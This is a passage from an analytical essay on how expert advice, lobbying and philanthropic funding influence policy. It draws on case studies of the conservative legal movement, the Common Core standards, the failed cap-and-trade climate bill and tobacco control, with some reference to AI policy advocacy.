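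If this conclusion is right, experts might gain credibility by working inside government, as some AI specialists do through fellowships. But legislators might trust a specialist less if they knew that an advocacy movement's donors were paying the specialist's salary.

Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have. In the other, lobbying legislators' staff worked when the lobbyist took them to dinner but not when they talked in the capitol building. Neither experiment showed that policy expertise alone reliably changed what legislators did.

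### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which looks irrational if their job is to change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly give sympathetic legislators free research, political intelligence and labour instead. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff to pursue them all, so the help lets her do more of what she already wanted to do.

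A simplified version of their model shows why the choice of legislator matters. Suppose that a senator's office has *E* hours of work to give each month and spends a share *s* of them on the bill requiring companies to screen DNA orders. The biologists who support the bill could save the office *g* hours, for example by writing a speech the senator was going to give anyway. If the office divides the saved time in the same way as the rest, then:

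extra work on the bill = *s* × *g*

Alternatively, the biologists could work alongside the office, adding *m* hours for every hour its staff spend on the bill. If the staff keep to their usual hours, then:

extra work on the bill = *m* × *s* × *E*

If the office has 100 staff hours a month and spends a fifth of them on the bill, the biologists add only four hours of work on the bill when they save the staff 20 hours by writing a speech. Matching the staff hour for hour also takes the biologists 20 hours, but all 20 go to the bill. Hall and Deardorff compare this second arrangement to a matching grant and think lobbying usually resembles it. It may also draw staff away from other issues, because each hour they spend on the bill now achieves more. In an office that doesn't care about the bill, *s* is zero and neither kind of help achieves anything.

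The theory predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially powerful ones such as committee leaders, and will seldom approach undecided legislators. It also predicts that legislators will welcome like-minded groups even if they can't offer votes or campaign money. This is encouraging for an expert movement, although a rich industry can afford to give its allies much more help.

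Hall and Deardorff still expect lobbyists to sometimes try to change legislators' minds. They think this makes sense when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt, but they consider this combination uncommon.

The experiments fit much of this theory, but they were not designed to test it. Camp and colleagues' lobbyists approached legislators chosen at random, many of whom presumably had little interest in the bills, and the theory predicts that lobbying such legislators will fail. The northern experiments also left out party leaders, in one case because the lobbyist needed to contact all of them. The theory predicts that lobbying should have the most effect on those leaders. The text of the bills was also largely settled by the time the lobbyists made their case, so experts had little left to help write.

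Crowley and colleagues came closer to testing the theory, because their researchers offered help with what each office was already doing. Demand for this help was high. In an earlier pilot, ten congressional offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and other help, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. If the theory is right, such help should make legislators more active on the issue, yet treated offices were no more likely than the others to introduce child and family bills. This isn't strong evidence against the theory, since 92 per cent of all the offices in the trial introduced at least one such bill, leaving little room for an increase.

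The theory also gives campaign contributions a modest role. They may get a lobbyist into a meeting with an allied legislator, where the lobbyist can offer help. Kalla and Broockman's results support the first step, getting the meeting, but provide almost no evidence about the second, offering help.

Research changed the Brazilian mayors' minds, but they presumably all wanted to collect more tax already, and the session showed them a way to do it. Evidence that DNA screening works could similarly win over a senator who worries about engineered viruses but doubts that anything can be done. It would probably not make an indifferent senator start to worry.

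### Does Congress follow the public on AI?

If legislators mainly accept help with what they already care about, it matters how they come to care about a subject. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied this for AI by comparing 4.9 million public tweets from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets by members of Congress. He sorted both sets by whether they presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or international competition.

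Public attention to AI appeared to lead congressional attention. When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on the subject that week, 22 per cent above its average. An equivalent rise in congressional tweeting predicted only 2 per cent more tweets from the public. The public's apparent effect on Congress was 20 per cent for tweets about innovation, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for competition. The estimates for ethics and competition were not statistically significant.

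Ethics still grew from almost nothing to about half of the AI tweets by members of Congress, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. The members must have picked up the subject from somewhere other than the public. Experts and campaigners are plausible sources, but Schiff did not measure their influence.

These results are correlations, so a news event could have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet. The "public" here is people who used the hashtag #AI, and they are probably keener on technology than most voters.

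### Is a new issue easier to influence?

Expert advice is likely to matter more on a new, technical issue that gets little public attention. Few legislators have taken a position they would have to abandon, and their parties may not have one either. Other sources of information are scarce, and opponents may not have organised yet.

Legislators who have no firm view on an issue may be easy to persuade, but Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that they also have little reason to work on it. An expert might convince twenty senators that DNA screening is sensible without finding one who will spend a month on the bill.

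None of these experiments shows that novelty makes advice more effective. To test this, researchers would have to compare the effects of the same kind of advice on new and familiar issues. The nearest evidence is Schiff and Schiff's finding that legislators responded more to the emails about AI if their state had not yet passed a law on it. But those states may differ from the others in many ways, and the responses were only clicks and webinar participation. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, so a lack of expertise does not by itself make legislators seek advice.

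In Camp and colleagues' southern experiment, the advocate had no detectable effect on the veterans' bills, even though nobody outside the experiment was lobbying on them. Legislators are therefore not necessarily easier to influence on issues that attract little lobbying. Veterans' benefits are a familiar subject, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about technically novel issues.

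AI stopped being an obscure issue soon after the 2021 emails. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023 and reports a significant rise in support for regulation among local policymakers. By the second survey, a majority of the Republicans among them supported it. Many local policymakers may have been open to advice during that year, but those who have since taken a public position on AI will probably be harder to persuade.

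## What has philanthropic money achieved in policy, and when has it backfired?

American foundations have paid for much bigger efforts than the 45-minute session that persuaded some Brazilian mayors to send reminder letters. They helped conservatives gain a strong position in the country's courts and law schools, helped persuade 45 states to adopt the same school standards, and backed a carbon emissions bill that passed the House but never came to a vote in the Senate. The legal campaign took decades, and its gains have lasted. The school standards spread in two years and then lost much of their public support, although most states kept most of the text. The campaign for the carbon bill may have made the next attempt harder.

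Critics say the school and climate campaigns provoked a backlash, meaning that the campaigns or their victories caused organised opposition or a loss of support. Organised opposition of this kind is called counter-mobilisation. People who expect to lose from a policy raise money, form groups and recruit politicians to stop it. The existence of opponents does not prove a backlash, because they might have organised anyway.

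### Three decades of training lawyers

In the 1970s, American conservatives who disliked the courts' rulings had few professors, litigators or judges who could argue for a different reading of the law. *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (Teles, 2008) draws on the archives of several conservative groups and of the John M. Olin Foundation, a major funder, to describe how they gained more. Teles found that donors and organisers learned by trial and error, without a master plan, and that some early projects failed.

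The first conservative public-interest law firms, non-profits that bring cases to change the law, were an early disappointment. The Claremont Review of Books quotes Teles's description of the movement as "outsmarted and undermanned in the 1970s". In his account, the first firms relied on business money, and businesses often cared more about their own interests than about legal principle. A second generation of firms, including the Institute for Justice, picked cases for the principle at stake.

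Donors also funded academics. The law professor Henry Manne ran summer seminars that taught economics to other law professors, and according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014) he became skilled at raising money from the Olin Foundation and the Liberty Fund. Scholars in his field, law and economics, judge legal rules by their economic effects, and many conservatives hoped the field would make lawyers more sceptical of regulation. Crooked Timber (2009), a blog by academics, describes two ways the field became established. Olin and other donors paid for programmes at existing law schools, including Berkeley's, which was not conservative, and Manne built up George Mason University's law school as an openly libertarian institution.

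Olin also offered fellowships with the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. The fellowships gave conservatives and moderates who wanted academic careers a paid position at a law school for a year or two (Cady, 2010).

In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Somin (2009) thinks Teles's most important finding is that lasting legal change needs a supply of trained advocates, law firms and judges as well as demand from voters or interest groups. Foundations could pay for much of the supply, but the demand came largely from the Republican Party, whose presidents appointed the judges.

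This makes it hard to say how much the donors achieved. Cady quotes Teles as saying that it was too early to tell whether the fellowships worked, and very difficult to separate their effect from that of a changing legal culture. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a review of the book, connects the movement's rise to the broader political changes of the Reagan years. It also treats law and economics as the least important of the movement's three parts, behind the law firms and the Federalist Society. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, points out that Teles wrote little about Reagan's appointment of prominent academics to the federal appeals courts. Those appointments depended on Reagan winning the election, but also on there being prominent conservative legal scholars for him to appoint.

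The movement has made larger gains since Teles wrote. By the end of 2020, Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine Supreme Court justices. In 2024 the Court overturned a 40-year-old rule that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. This will probably make it harder for agencies to apply old statutes to new technologies. The movement had helped to train or promote plenty of candidates for the Court, though its donors did not cause the deaths, retirements and election results that gave these presidents seats to fill.

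Philanthropy Daily calls the movement one of philanthropy's great success stories and credits its founders' ideas and its donors' "steadfast support". That may be right, but people study this case because it succeeded, and nobody seems to have counted the donors who funded people and institutions for thirty years without success.

### Forty-five states in two years

The Common Core is a set of standards for what American schoolchildren should be able to do in English and mathematics at each grade. States and school districts still choose the teaching materials. Every earlier attempt at national standards since the 1950s had failed because states resented federal interference in their schools.

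In the summer of 2008, Gene Wilhoit, who directed an association of state school chiefs, and David Coleman, an advocate of common standards, asked Bill and Melinda Gates to pay for a new attempt at such standards. The Gates Foundation then spent more than $200 million on developing the Common Core standards and building political support for them, according to *How Bill Gates Pulled Off the Swift Common Core Revolution*, a 2014 Washington Post article by Lyndsey Layton reposted by Portside. Many other foundations contributed too, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Common Core State Standards*.

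The Gates Foundation gave money to groups that usually opposed each other, including the two main teachers' unions, the US Chamber of Commerce, and policy groups on the left and right. The Hunt Institute, an education group in North Carolina, received more than $5 million and coordinated over a dozen organisations. A Gates official directed weekly conference calls where these organisations discussed which states were wavering and who should travel there to testify.

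Gates money also paid for research on the standards. The Thomas B. Fordham Institute, a conservative think tank, used a $959,116 grant to study the draft and called it "clearly superior" to many states' existing standards. Sarah Reckhow, who studies philanthropy and education policy, told Layton that foundations usually test an idea on a small scale, let outside researchers see if it works and only then promote it. With the Common Core, the Gates Foundation paid for the standards and their promotion at the same time.

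The federal government then offered $4.3 billion in education grants through Race to the Top, a competition that favoured states that adopted high standards. This was more than twenty times what the Gates Foundation spent on the Common Core, and it came during a recession, when states were short of money. The foundation gave $2.7 million to help 24 states write their applications. Within two years of the meeting with the Gateses, 45 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the Common Core.

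It is unclear how much of this the foundation caused. Kentucky's education commissioner said his state could not have done the work without Gates money. But the governors and school chiefs had wanted common standards before they approached Gates, and many states might not have adopted them so quickly without the federal competition. Several senior Education Department officials had come from the foundation or groups it funded, and Portside reports that this exchange of staff made it hard to tell how much the foundation and the administration had influenced each other. The foundation probably deserves more credit for making the standards available and acceptable by 2010 than for each state's final decision.

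Kentucky agreed to the standards before the final draft was public, and in many states no elected legislator voted on them. This sped up adoption, but it meant few politicians had publicly defended the standards before opponents appeared.

### How the Common Core lost the public

The Common Core standards met almost no opposition until summer 2013, when local groups from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and federal power, began to protest. Some people called the standards "Obamacore". Wilhoit had foreseen the problem and had persuaded the Obama administration to remove the words "Common Core" from the rules of Race to the Top. Most states competing for the money chose the Common Core anyway, because it was the easiest way to qualify. Some teachers' groups on the left also objected, mainly to Gates's influence and motives.

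Education Next, an education policy journal, asks about the standards in an annual poll. The figures below show support as a share of all respondents, including those with no view. They come from *Support for Common Core Continues to Decline, Poll Says* (Loewus, 2016), Education Next's *EdStat*, and *Public Support Grows for Higher Teacher Pay and Expanded School Choice* (Henderson, Houston and colleagues, 2020).

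| Year | Support for the Common Core |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 65% |
| 2015 | 49% |
| 2016 | 42% |
| 2017 | 41% |
| 2018 | 45% |
| 2019 | 50% |

Support for the Common Core standards fell from 65 per cent in 2013 to 42 per cent in 2016, while opposition rose from 13 per cent to 42 per cent, according to Education Next. Among people who took a side, support therefore fell from 83 per cent to 50 per cent. Peterson, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Common Core Brand Taints Opinion on Standards*, put that share at 90 per cent in 2012, but they warn that a change in the order of the possible answers in 2013 makes earlier results hard to compare. Most of the fall was among Republicans. Among Republicans who took a side, support fell from 82 per cent in 2013 to 39 per cent in 2016, when 60 per cent of Democrats who took a side still supported the standards.

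The pollsters also asked a randomly chosen half of respondents about "standards that are the same" across the states, without naming the Common Core. In 2016, two-thirds of those who took a side supported such standards, compared with half when the question used the name. The name alone therefore reduced support by about 17 percentage points. Support for the unnamed version had also fallen, but by less, so much of the hostility was apparently to what people associated with the Common Core rather than to common standards themselves.

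Three states had withdrawn from the Common Core by June 2014. WGBH's *Tough Week for the Common Core* (2014) reported that states that dropped the standards faced bills of tens of millions of dollars to replace them. Oklahoma's governor, who signed her state's repeal, had once advocated the standards. By January 2017, eight of the 46 adopters (apparently counting the District of Columbia) had repealed or withdrawn the standards, 21 had changed them and 17 had left them alone, according to Sparks (2017). A closer look at nine of the states that made changes found that they had kept more than three-quarters of the mathematics or English standards as they were. Some states, such as New York, kept revised standards under another name, according to The Conversation's *Betsy DeVos said Common Core was dead*.

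Thirty-eight of the 46 adopters, or 83 per cent, still had the standards in some form, although they had become a political liability. The standards may have lasted partly because repeal was expensive and schools had already bought materials. Politicians could also satisfy angry voters by changing the name, which seems to have helped.

Education Week (2017) dates the political trouble to the federal incentives and to the period when teachers were searching for suitable materials and worrying about new tests. This suggests that the campaign paid too little attention to implementation, when the policy reached people who had not asked for it. There is also little evidence that the standards helped children. Education Next's *Common Standards Aren't Enough* describes an early study that found such standards had no effect on two of four test results and small negative effects on the other two.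 Better evidence before adoption might have changed the plan, or at least helped its defenders argue for it.

### The climate bill and its money

A cap-and-trade system limits total pollution and gives or sells companies permits that add up to the limit. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to one that can't. The United States had used such a system against acid rain since 1990, and the system cut pollution at a lower cost than expected. Many environmentalists wanted to do the same for greenhouse gases, partly because a market-based policy might attract Republicans.

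In 2007, several large environmental organisations and more than two dozen chief executives launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to negotiate a climate bill that both groups could support. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) traces what followed. USCAP published its plan in January 2009, the month Barack Obama became president. In June the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, where opponents can usually use the filibuster to block a bill with fewer than 60 supporters out of 100, one compromise after another collapsed. The Democratic leader gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

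Large foundations had prepared for this opportunity by commissioning *Design to Win*, a 2007 strategy report that recommended a cap on carbon emissions and much more philanthropic spending. *Climate Shift* (Nisbet, 2011) examined 1,248 grants from nine foundations that had sponsored the strategy or followed it. The grants totaled $368 million between 2008 and 2010, but only $39 million was for work on cap and trade. Estimates of what the campaign itself cost vary with what they include, and some cited in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) come to nearly $100 million.

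Nisbet concluded that the push for the bill may have been the best-financed political cause in American history. He found that environmental groups spent more on climate and energy in 2009 than the conservative groups and trade associations on the other side. But most of the environmental groups' money was in charities, which can do only limited lobbying, while trade associations have a different tax status and do not face those limits.

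| In 2009 | Environmental side | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on climate and energy | $394 million | $259 million |
| Share free of limits on lobbying | 19% | About two-thirds |
| Amount free of those limits | About $75 million | About $173 million |
| Lobbying on all issues, including allied companies | $229 million | $272 million |

The third row is the product of the first two. The environmental groups had 50 per cent more to spend, but their opponents had more than twice as much money they could freely use for lobbying. The last row covers every subject the organisations lobbied on, so it measures their capacity rather than their spending on this bill.

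Many environmentalists rejected Nisbet's account. Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) calculated that advertising that might have undermined the bill outweighed the rest by almost five to one, counting oil companies' image advertising. But this figure includes Shell, which Nisbet lists among the companies that supported cap and trade. Skocpol thinks Nisbet considerably overstated the reformers' resources, but agrees that this was probably the best-funded legislative effort environmentalists had ever made. On either account, the reformers had enough money to run a large national campaign, so it is more useful to ask what they spent it on.

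### Would local support have saved it?

Skocpol blames the campaign's strategy of seeking a bargain among insiders, which she argues could hardly succeed because American politics had changed so much. The environmental groups assumed that chief executives could deliver Republican votes, and they negotiated with those executives from a weak position. A company in USCAP could bargain for free permits while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had to defend whatever they agreed to, so they kept making concessions.

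The public was supposed to support the general idea of cap and trade and leave the details to others. Shortly before the House vote, only 24 per cent of people in one poll said they understood what the term meant. Opponents told families that the policy would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

Skocpol compares this with the campaign for Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions and community groups, spent about $47 million, including $27 million from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies. It began organising in dozens of states before Obama took office, and the climate campaign had no comparable network. HCAN wanted a government-run insurance plan, failed to get it, and still pressed Democrats to pass the rest. When the party lost a crucial Senate seat in January 2010, HCAN's local groups urged members of Congress to pass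 the bill.

Clean Energy Works, a coalition supporting the bill, did deploy about 200 field organisers in 28 states. But it started only after the House vote, and Skocpol thinks its messages about jobs and security were too vague to help people understand what the bill would do. So her argument is mainly about when local organising begins and whether local groups have any say in the policy.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Democrats could pass health reform almost alone, but the climate bill needed Republican votes because some Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose it. Skocpol infers that HCAN was crucial from when and where it worked, but the Washington insiders she and a colleague interviewed dismissed its role. It is also unclear whether local climate groups could have won over a senator from a coal state. Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*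 rejects her claim that the partnership with business was the main problem.

Some environmentalists blame the recession for the climate bill's failure. Skocpol replies that the House still passed the bill and Congress still passed health reform. The recession therefore did not make all reform impossible, but it may have hurt the climate bill more than health reform. People who feared for their jobs had a new reason to want secure health insurance, while a cap on carbon threatened to raise their energy bills. Nisbet also found that public concern about climate change fell as unemployment rose.

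The filibuster explains more. The Senate had voted on earlier cap-and-trade bills three times:

- 43 senators supported the bill in 2003
- 38 did in 2005
- 48 did in 2008, when supporters said at least six absent colleagues would have joined them if the bill had come close to passing

Even the most hopeful count in 2008 was 54 votes, six short of the 60 needed. Democrats then gained seats, but Republicans who had supported climate bills withdrew their support. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* considers the radicalisation of the Republican Party the root cause of the failure, and Skocpol also stresses it. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) points out that most legislation in the United States fails.

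Corporate lobbying probably made some difference to the Waxman–Markey bill. Rode and a co-author measured its effect by combining lobbying records with estimates of how the bill would affect the value of listed companies. According to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 per cent, even though the companies that expected to gain outspent those that expected to lose. This agrees with other evidence that a dollar spent on stopping a policy usually achieves more than one spent on passing it. By the same estimate, the bill would have had a 45 per cent chance of failing if nobody had lobbied.

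A better local campaign might have helped, but with the 60-vote rule and so few willing Republicans, I am not confident that it could have passed the bill.

### Do donors tame movements?

Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, found that the large climate funders favoured "insider" groups that seek compromise over "outsider" groups that specialise in grassroots organising. This looks like channelling, in which funders steer a movement's goals or tactics.

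The best-known research on channelling concerns the civil rights movement. The sociologists Jenkins and Eckert argued in 1986 that foundations mostly responded to Black protest that had already begun, and gave mainly to moderate organisations with professional staff. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis describes a more direct case from the 1920s, when the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was campaigning against lynching and mob violence. She argues that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, used its money to move the organisation towards education. That work eventually led to the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, so a donor can divert a movement from its own priorities and still contribute to a major victory.

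Donors can channel a movement by persuading groups to change, or by helping the groups they already like to outgrow the rest. The climate case looks more like the second. Fred Krupp, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund and a leader of USCAP, publicly called for cooperation with business in 1986, two decades before the foundations commissioned *Design to Win*, so they didn't need to persuade him. Of the $368 million that Nisbet traced, $182 million went to 25 organisations, 14 of which were leaders in the push for cap and trade. Other approaches had less money, and when that push failed there was little to replace it.

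Funders sometimes prefer outside pressure to working with insiders. Atlantic Philanthropies chose the outside-pressure plan of Health Care for America Now (HCAN), which attacked insurance companies while other reformers were negotiating with them. Funding can also produce results the donor didn't want. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, as law and economics became respectable, moderate liberals came to dominate it and the work became more mathematical, which probably disappointed the Olin Foundation, one of the field's funders.

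Money may also discourage criticism without changing anyone's goals. Jay Greene, an education researcher, told Layton that the Gates Foundation's dominance had subtly muffled dissent about education policy. Gates replied that the foundation paid people to look into things, not to say they liked the Common Core. Both could be right, since a group that hopes for another grant may keep its doubts to itself even if nobody asks it to.

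An expert movement has no mass membership for donors to tame, so its main risk is probably that everyone makes the same mistake. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* reports that the climate foundations wanted experts to decide where money would do the most good. It says they gave $1.3 billion to the ClimateWorks Foundation and $940 million to the Energy Foundation from 2008 onwards, much of it for work abroad. If a few advisers misjudge the politics, most of the movement may follow them.

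### When a campaign creates its own opponents

Olson's reasoning about why small groups organise also suggests that a campaign can provoke opposition simply by making progress. In an invented example, five firms would each lose $20 million from a new rule and could stop it with a $1 million counter-campaign. If the rule has a 2 per cent chance of passing, each firm's expected loss is $400,000, and no firm has reason to pay for the counter-campaign alone. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, each firm's expected loss is $10 million, and any of them would pay for it.

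Something similar happened with climate advertising. In 2008 Al Gore announced that his Alliance for Climate Protection would spend $300 million over three years. Nisbet reports that a coal industry coalition used the expected $100 million a year to raise more from its own members, and increased its advertising budget to $31 million. That was nearly as much as the $34 million Gore's group actually spent on advertising in 2009.

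Much of the opposition to the climate bill predated the campaign. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) lists corporations, trade associations, conservative think tanks, foundations and public relations firms among the organisations that resist climate action. Skocpol describes conservative groups that had worked against carbon limits for years, and argues that the 2009 campaign mobilised them further and left them stronger. In 2010, Tea Party voters and donors defeated several Republicans in primary elections, including Mike Castle, who had supported the House bill. Other Republicans could see that they might lose a primary if they voted for climate legislation.

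It is hard to know how much of this the climate campaign caused. The Tea Party was also furious about health reform, government spending and Obama himself, and would probably have challenged moderate Republicans even without a climate bill. Health reform provoked at least as much anger, but its supporters had won a law by the 2010 elections, while the climate campaigners had suffered much of the political damage without getting one.

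AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* likewise argues that proposing a flawed bill and losing is harmful, because the bill gives opponents something to rally against. Its main advice, partly addressed to AI safety campaigners, is to form alliances in both parties.

The first opponents of the Common Core, by contrast, were local activists with no profits at stake, who organised three years after most states had decided to adopt the standards. Olson's theory would not have predicted their opposition. Campaigners who watch only for industry opposition may overlook parents and teachers, who may not care about a policy until it changes what happens in the classroom.

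### Why the legal movement lasted

The legal movement's donors funded people and programmes that could be useful beyond a single decision. A trained lawyer can work on hundreds of cases over a career, and a law school programme can continue after a lost election. The climate campaign, by contrast, needed the support of 60 senators during one unusually favourable Congress. When it failed, the detailed agreement between companies and environmental groups was of very little use.

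The legal movement's early work also had less effect on the public. Few voters noticed its seminars for law professors, which did not raise anyone's bills or change their children's homework. Its later court victories affected millions of people, but by then the movement had its own professors, law firms and judges, and the support of a major party.

The legal movement's influence lasted partly because it focused on the federal courts. Federal judges serve for life, so a one-term president can shape the law for thirty years. Regulations are less secure because the next administration can weaken them or stop enforcing them. Donors who were equally patient but spent their money on lobbying for regulations would probably see less lasting results.

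The movement also succeeded while allied with only one party, which fits poorly with the advice to work with both. That alliance suited it because it could wait for a friendly president and Senate, and could keep the judges it gained. The climate bill, by contrast, needed votes from both parties at once.

Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The Common Core suggests that a quick campaign doesn't always fail, since most states kept standards they had adopted in a hurry. But the legal movement's donors could spend decades on trial and error. Donors who think a technology may become dangerous within a few years have less time to learn from failure, and more reason to risk a quick campaign like the one for the climate bill.

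## How did tobacco control succeed against a rich industry?

Anti-smoking campaigners overcame a much richer industry to win high taxes, smoke-free workplaces and limits on advertising. In the United States, the share of adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to just under 20 per cent in 2007. But most of the strong laws came at least forty years after the first good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the largest donors arrived after smoking had been declining for decades.

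### How the industry delayed regulation

In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published studies showing that people with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In response, American cigarette companies promised in a 1954 newspaper advertisement to pay for research on smoking and health. They funded such research for decades while telling the public that scientists had not settled the question. Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, described doubt as "our product" in a 1969 memo. That doubt gave politicians who wanted to avoid the subject a respectable excuse.

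In 1964 a committee of experts reporting to the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Few expert groups have had more authority, but the law that followed was weak. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and forbade states to require a different one. Lawyers call it pre-emption when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The warning also helped tobacco companies in court, where they could argue that smokers knew the risk.

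Experts worked out fairly early what stronger laws should contain. *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Puska and Daube, 2018) mentions a 1979 report in which a World Health Organization (WHO) committee set out a blueprint of policies. But the industry had allies among tobacco farmers and the politicians who represented them. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft history of the campaign prepared for a grant-maker, quotes a mid-2000s figure that tobacco still supplied 23 per cent of Kentucky's farm revenue.

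### City councils, leaked papers and state lawsuits

Research in the 1970s drew attention to the harm that smoke does to people nearby, such as waiters in smoky restaurants, who had not chosen the risk as smokers arguably had. According to Bridgespan (2017), a consultancy for non-profits, groups defending non-smokers grew quickly because of this research and got most of their money from concerned citizens. By 1992 more than 500 municipalities had passed ordinances to protect non-smokers.

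The industry found city councils harder to manage than Congress. It could not easily send lobbyists to hundreds of council meetings, and councillors heard from residents who disliked the smoke. So it asked state legislatures to pre-empt the cities' laws, and some did. These early local victories owed little to big donors and depended on ordinary people turning up, which a movement of experts alone would have struggled to arrange.

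In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California. The papers showed that people inside the company had accepted by the 1960s that nicotine was addictive. That spring, seven tobacco executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release millions more pages.

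Researchers used such papers to argue that tobacco met the legal definition of a drug. John Slade, a doctor with a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health foundation, searched court records, patents and industry newsletters for evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cited his work in 1996 when it announced that it would regulate nicotine. The citation is good evidence that his work affected the agency's reasoning. But the Supreme Court overturned the rule in 2000, and the FDA gained authority over tobacco only when Congress passed a law in 2009.

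Individual smokers had been suing tobacco companies since the 1950s and had nearly always lost, often because jurors blamed them for smoking. In 1994 Mississippi instead sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor. This avoided the problem of jurors blaming the plaintiff for smoking. Private lawyers took such cases for a share of any winnings, so states could sue without paying upfront for years of litigation. Other states soon filed similar suits.

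In 1997 tobacco companies and state attorneys general agreed on a national deal that would have let the FDA regulate tobacco and given the industry some protection from lawsuits. The National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had paid to set up, took part in the talks and by many accounts represented the White House there. Many other campaigners opposed any bargain with the industry. The bill to enact the deal failed in the Senate in 1998.

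The Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 was weaker than the 1997 deal. The companies promised 46 states $206 billion, stopped using cartoon characters in advertisements and paid for a new foundation to discourage smoking. They also raised their prices to cover the cost, which made smoking less attractive. Open Philanthropy reports that the tobacco control movement largely saw the settlement as a major disappointment. It is hard to say whether the campaigners who fought the 1997 deal were right. That deal would have given the FDA its powers over tobacco more than a decade earlier, but it would also have limited the lawsuits that had greatly weakened the industry.

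Campaigners won the money but did not control how states spent it. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *A Decade of Broken Promises* (2008) found that states had received $203.5 billion from tobacco taxes and settlements over ten years and spent $6.5 billion of it, or about 3 per cent, on preventing smoking and helping smokers quit. Colangelo's *Amid federal anti-tobacco cuts, NYS gets 'F' for prevention programs* (2026) reports that New York still receives over $1 billion a year from these sources, and that the American Lung Association wants it to spend more of that on prevention.

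### What one foundation bought with $700 million

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began its work on tobacco in 1991 and had spent nearly $700 million by 2009. Open Philanthropy gives these figures for some of the largest parts:

| Work | Approximate spending |
|---|---|
| State coalitions (the SmokeLess States programme) | $99 million |
| National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids | $95 million |
| Treatment for smokers who want to quit | $86 million |
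| Policy research, some of it on alcohol and drugs | $62 million |

The foundation could not pay for lobbying, so the state coalitions had to find matching money from others for it. By the time SmokeLess States ended in 2004, 35 of the states with coalitions had raised their cigarette taxes, by an average of 51 cents a pack. Eight coalitions had defeated or blocked bills that would have pre-empted stronger laws.

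Many of those taxes might have risen anyway. The National Academies point out that the National Cancer Institute funded similar work in 17 states from 1991, and that every state had some federal money for tobacco control by the mid-1990s. Many states were also short of revenue in the early 2000s, and a cigarette tax was a relatively popular way to raise it.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation hired independent evaluators to assess two decades of its tobacco work. Their report, *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011), concluded that nobody could divide the credit among the funders and advocates. The evaluators compared the task to working out how much of a winning football team's score was due to the coach. The number of state tobacco laws rose along with the foundation's grants, but the evaluators could not connect any particular law to the money.

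They could estimate what the policies themselves had achieved, and turned to the economist Chaloupka (2011) to do so. He used SimSmoke, an existing computer model of tobacco policies, to calculate that higher prices and smoke-free laws since 1993 had left the country with 5.3 million fewer smokers in 2010. He expected the same policies to prevent 2.1 million deaths by 2063. Chaloupka had a prior connection to the foundation, which had paid for his earlier research showing that higher prices reduce smoking among the young.

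From his figures the evaluators calculated that the foundation had spent $29 for each year of life saved. But this divides the benefits of everyone's work by one funder's spending. If the foundation caused only a share *a* of the benefits, then:

cost per year of life = $29 ÷ *a*

The grants cost $290 per year of life saved if the foundation deserves one-tenth of the credit, and $2,900 if it deserves one-hundredth. American health economists often consider $50,000 for a year of life reasonable, so the grants could have been excellent value even if the foundation's share is very small. Donors can make good grants in support of a large policy without ever being able to prove that the grants worked.

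The foundation's admirers tend to give it more credit than this. Congress had already banned smoking on most domestic flights by 1990, the year before the foundation began its tobacco work, but Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* lists smoking bans on aeroplanes among the changes that the foundation's money hastened. Some of the gains were also fragile, because the state coalitions tended to fade once the grants stopped and inflation erodes a tax set in cents per pack.

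### Did the advertisements work?

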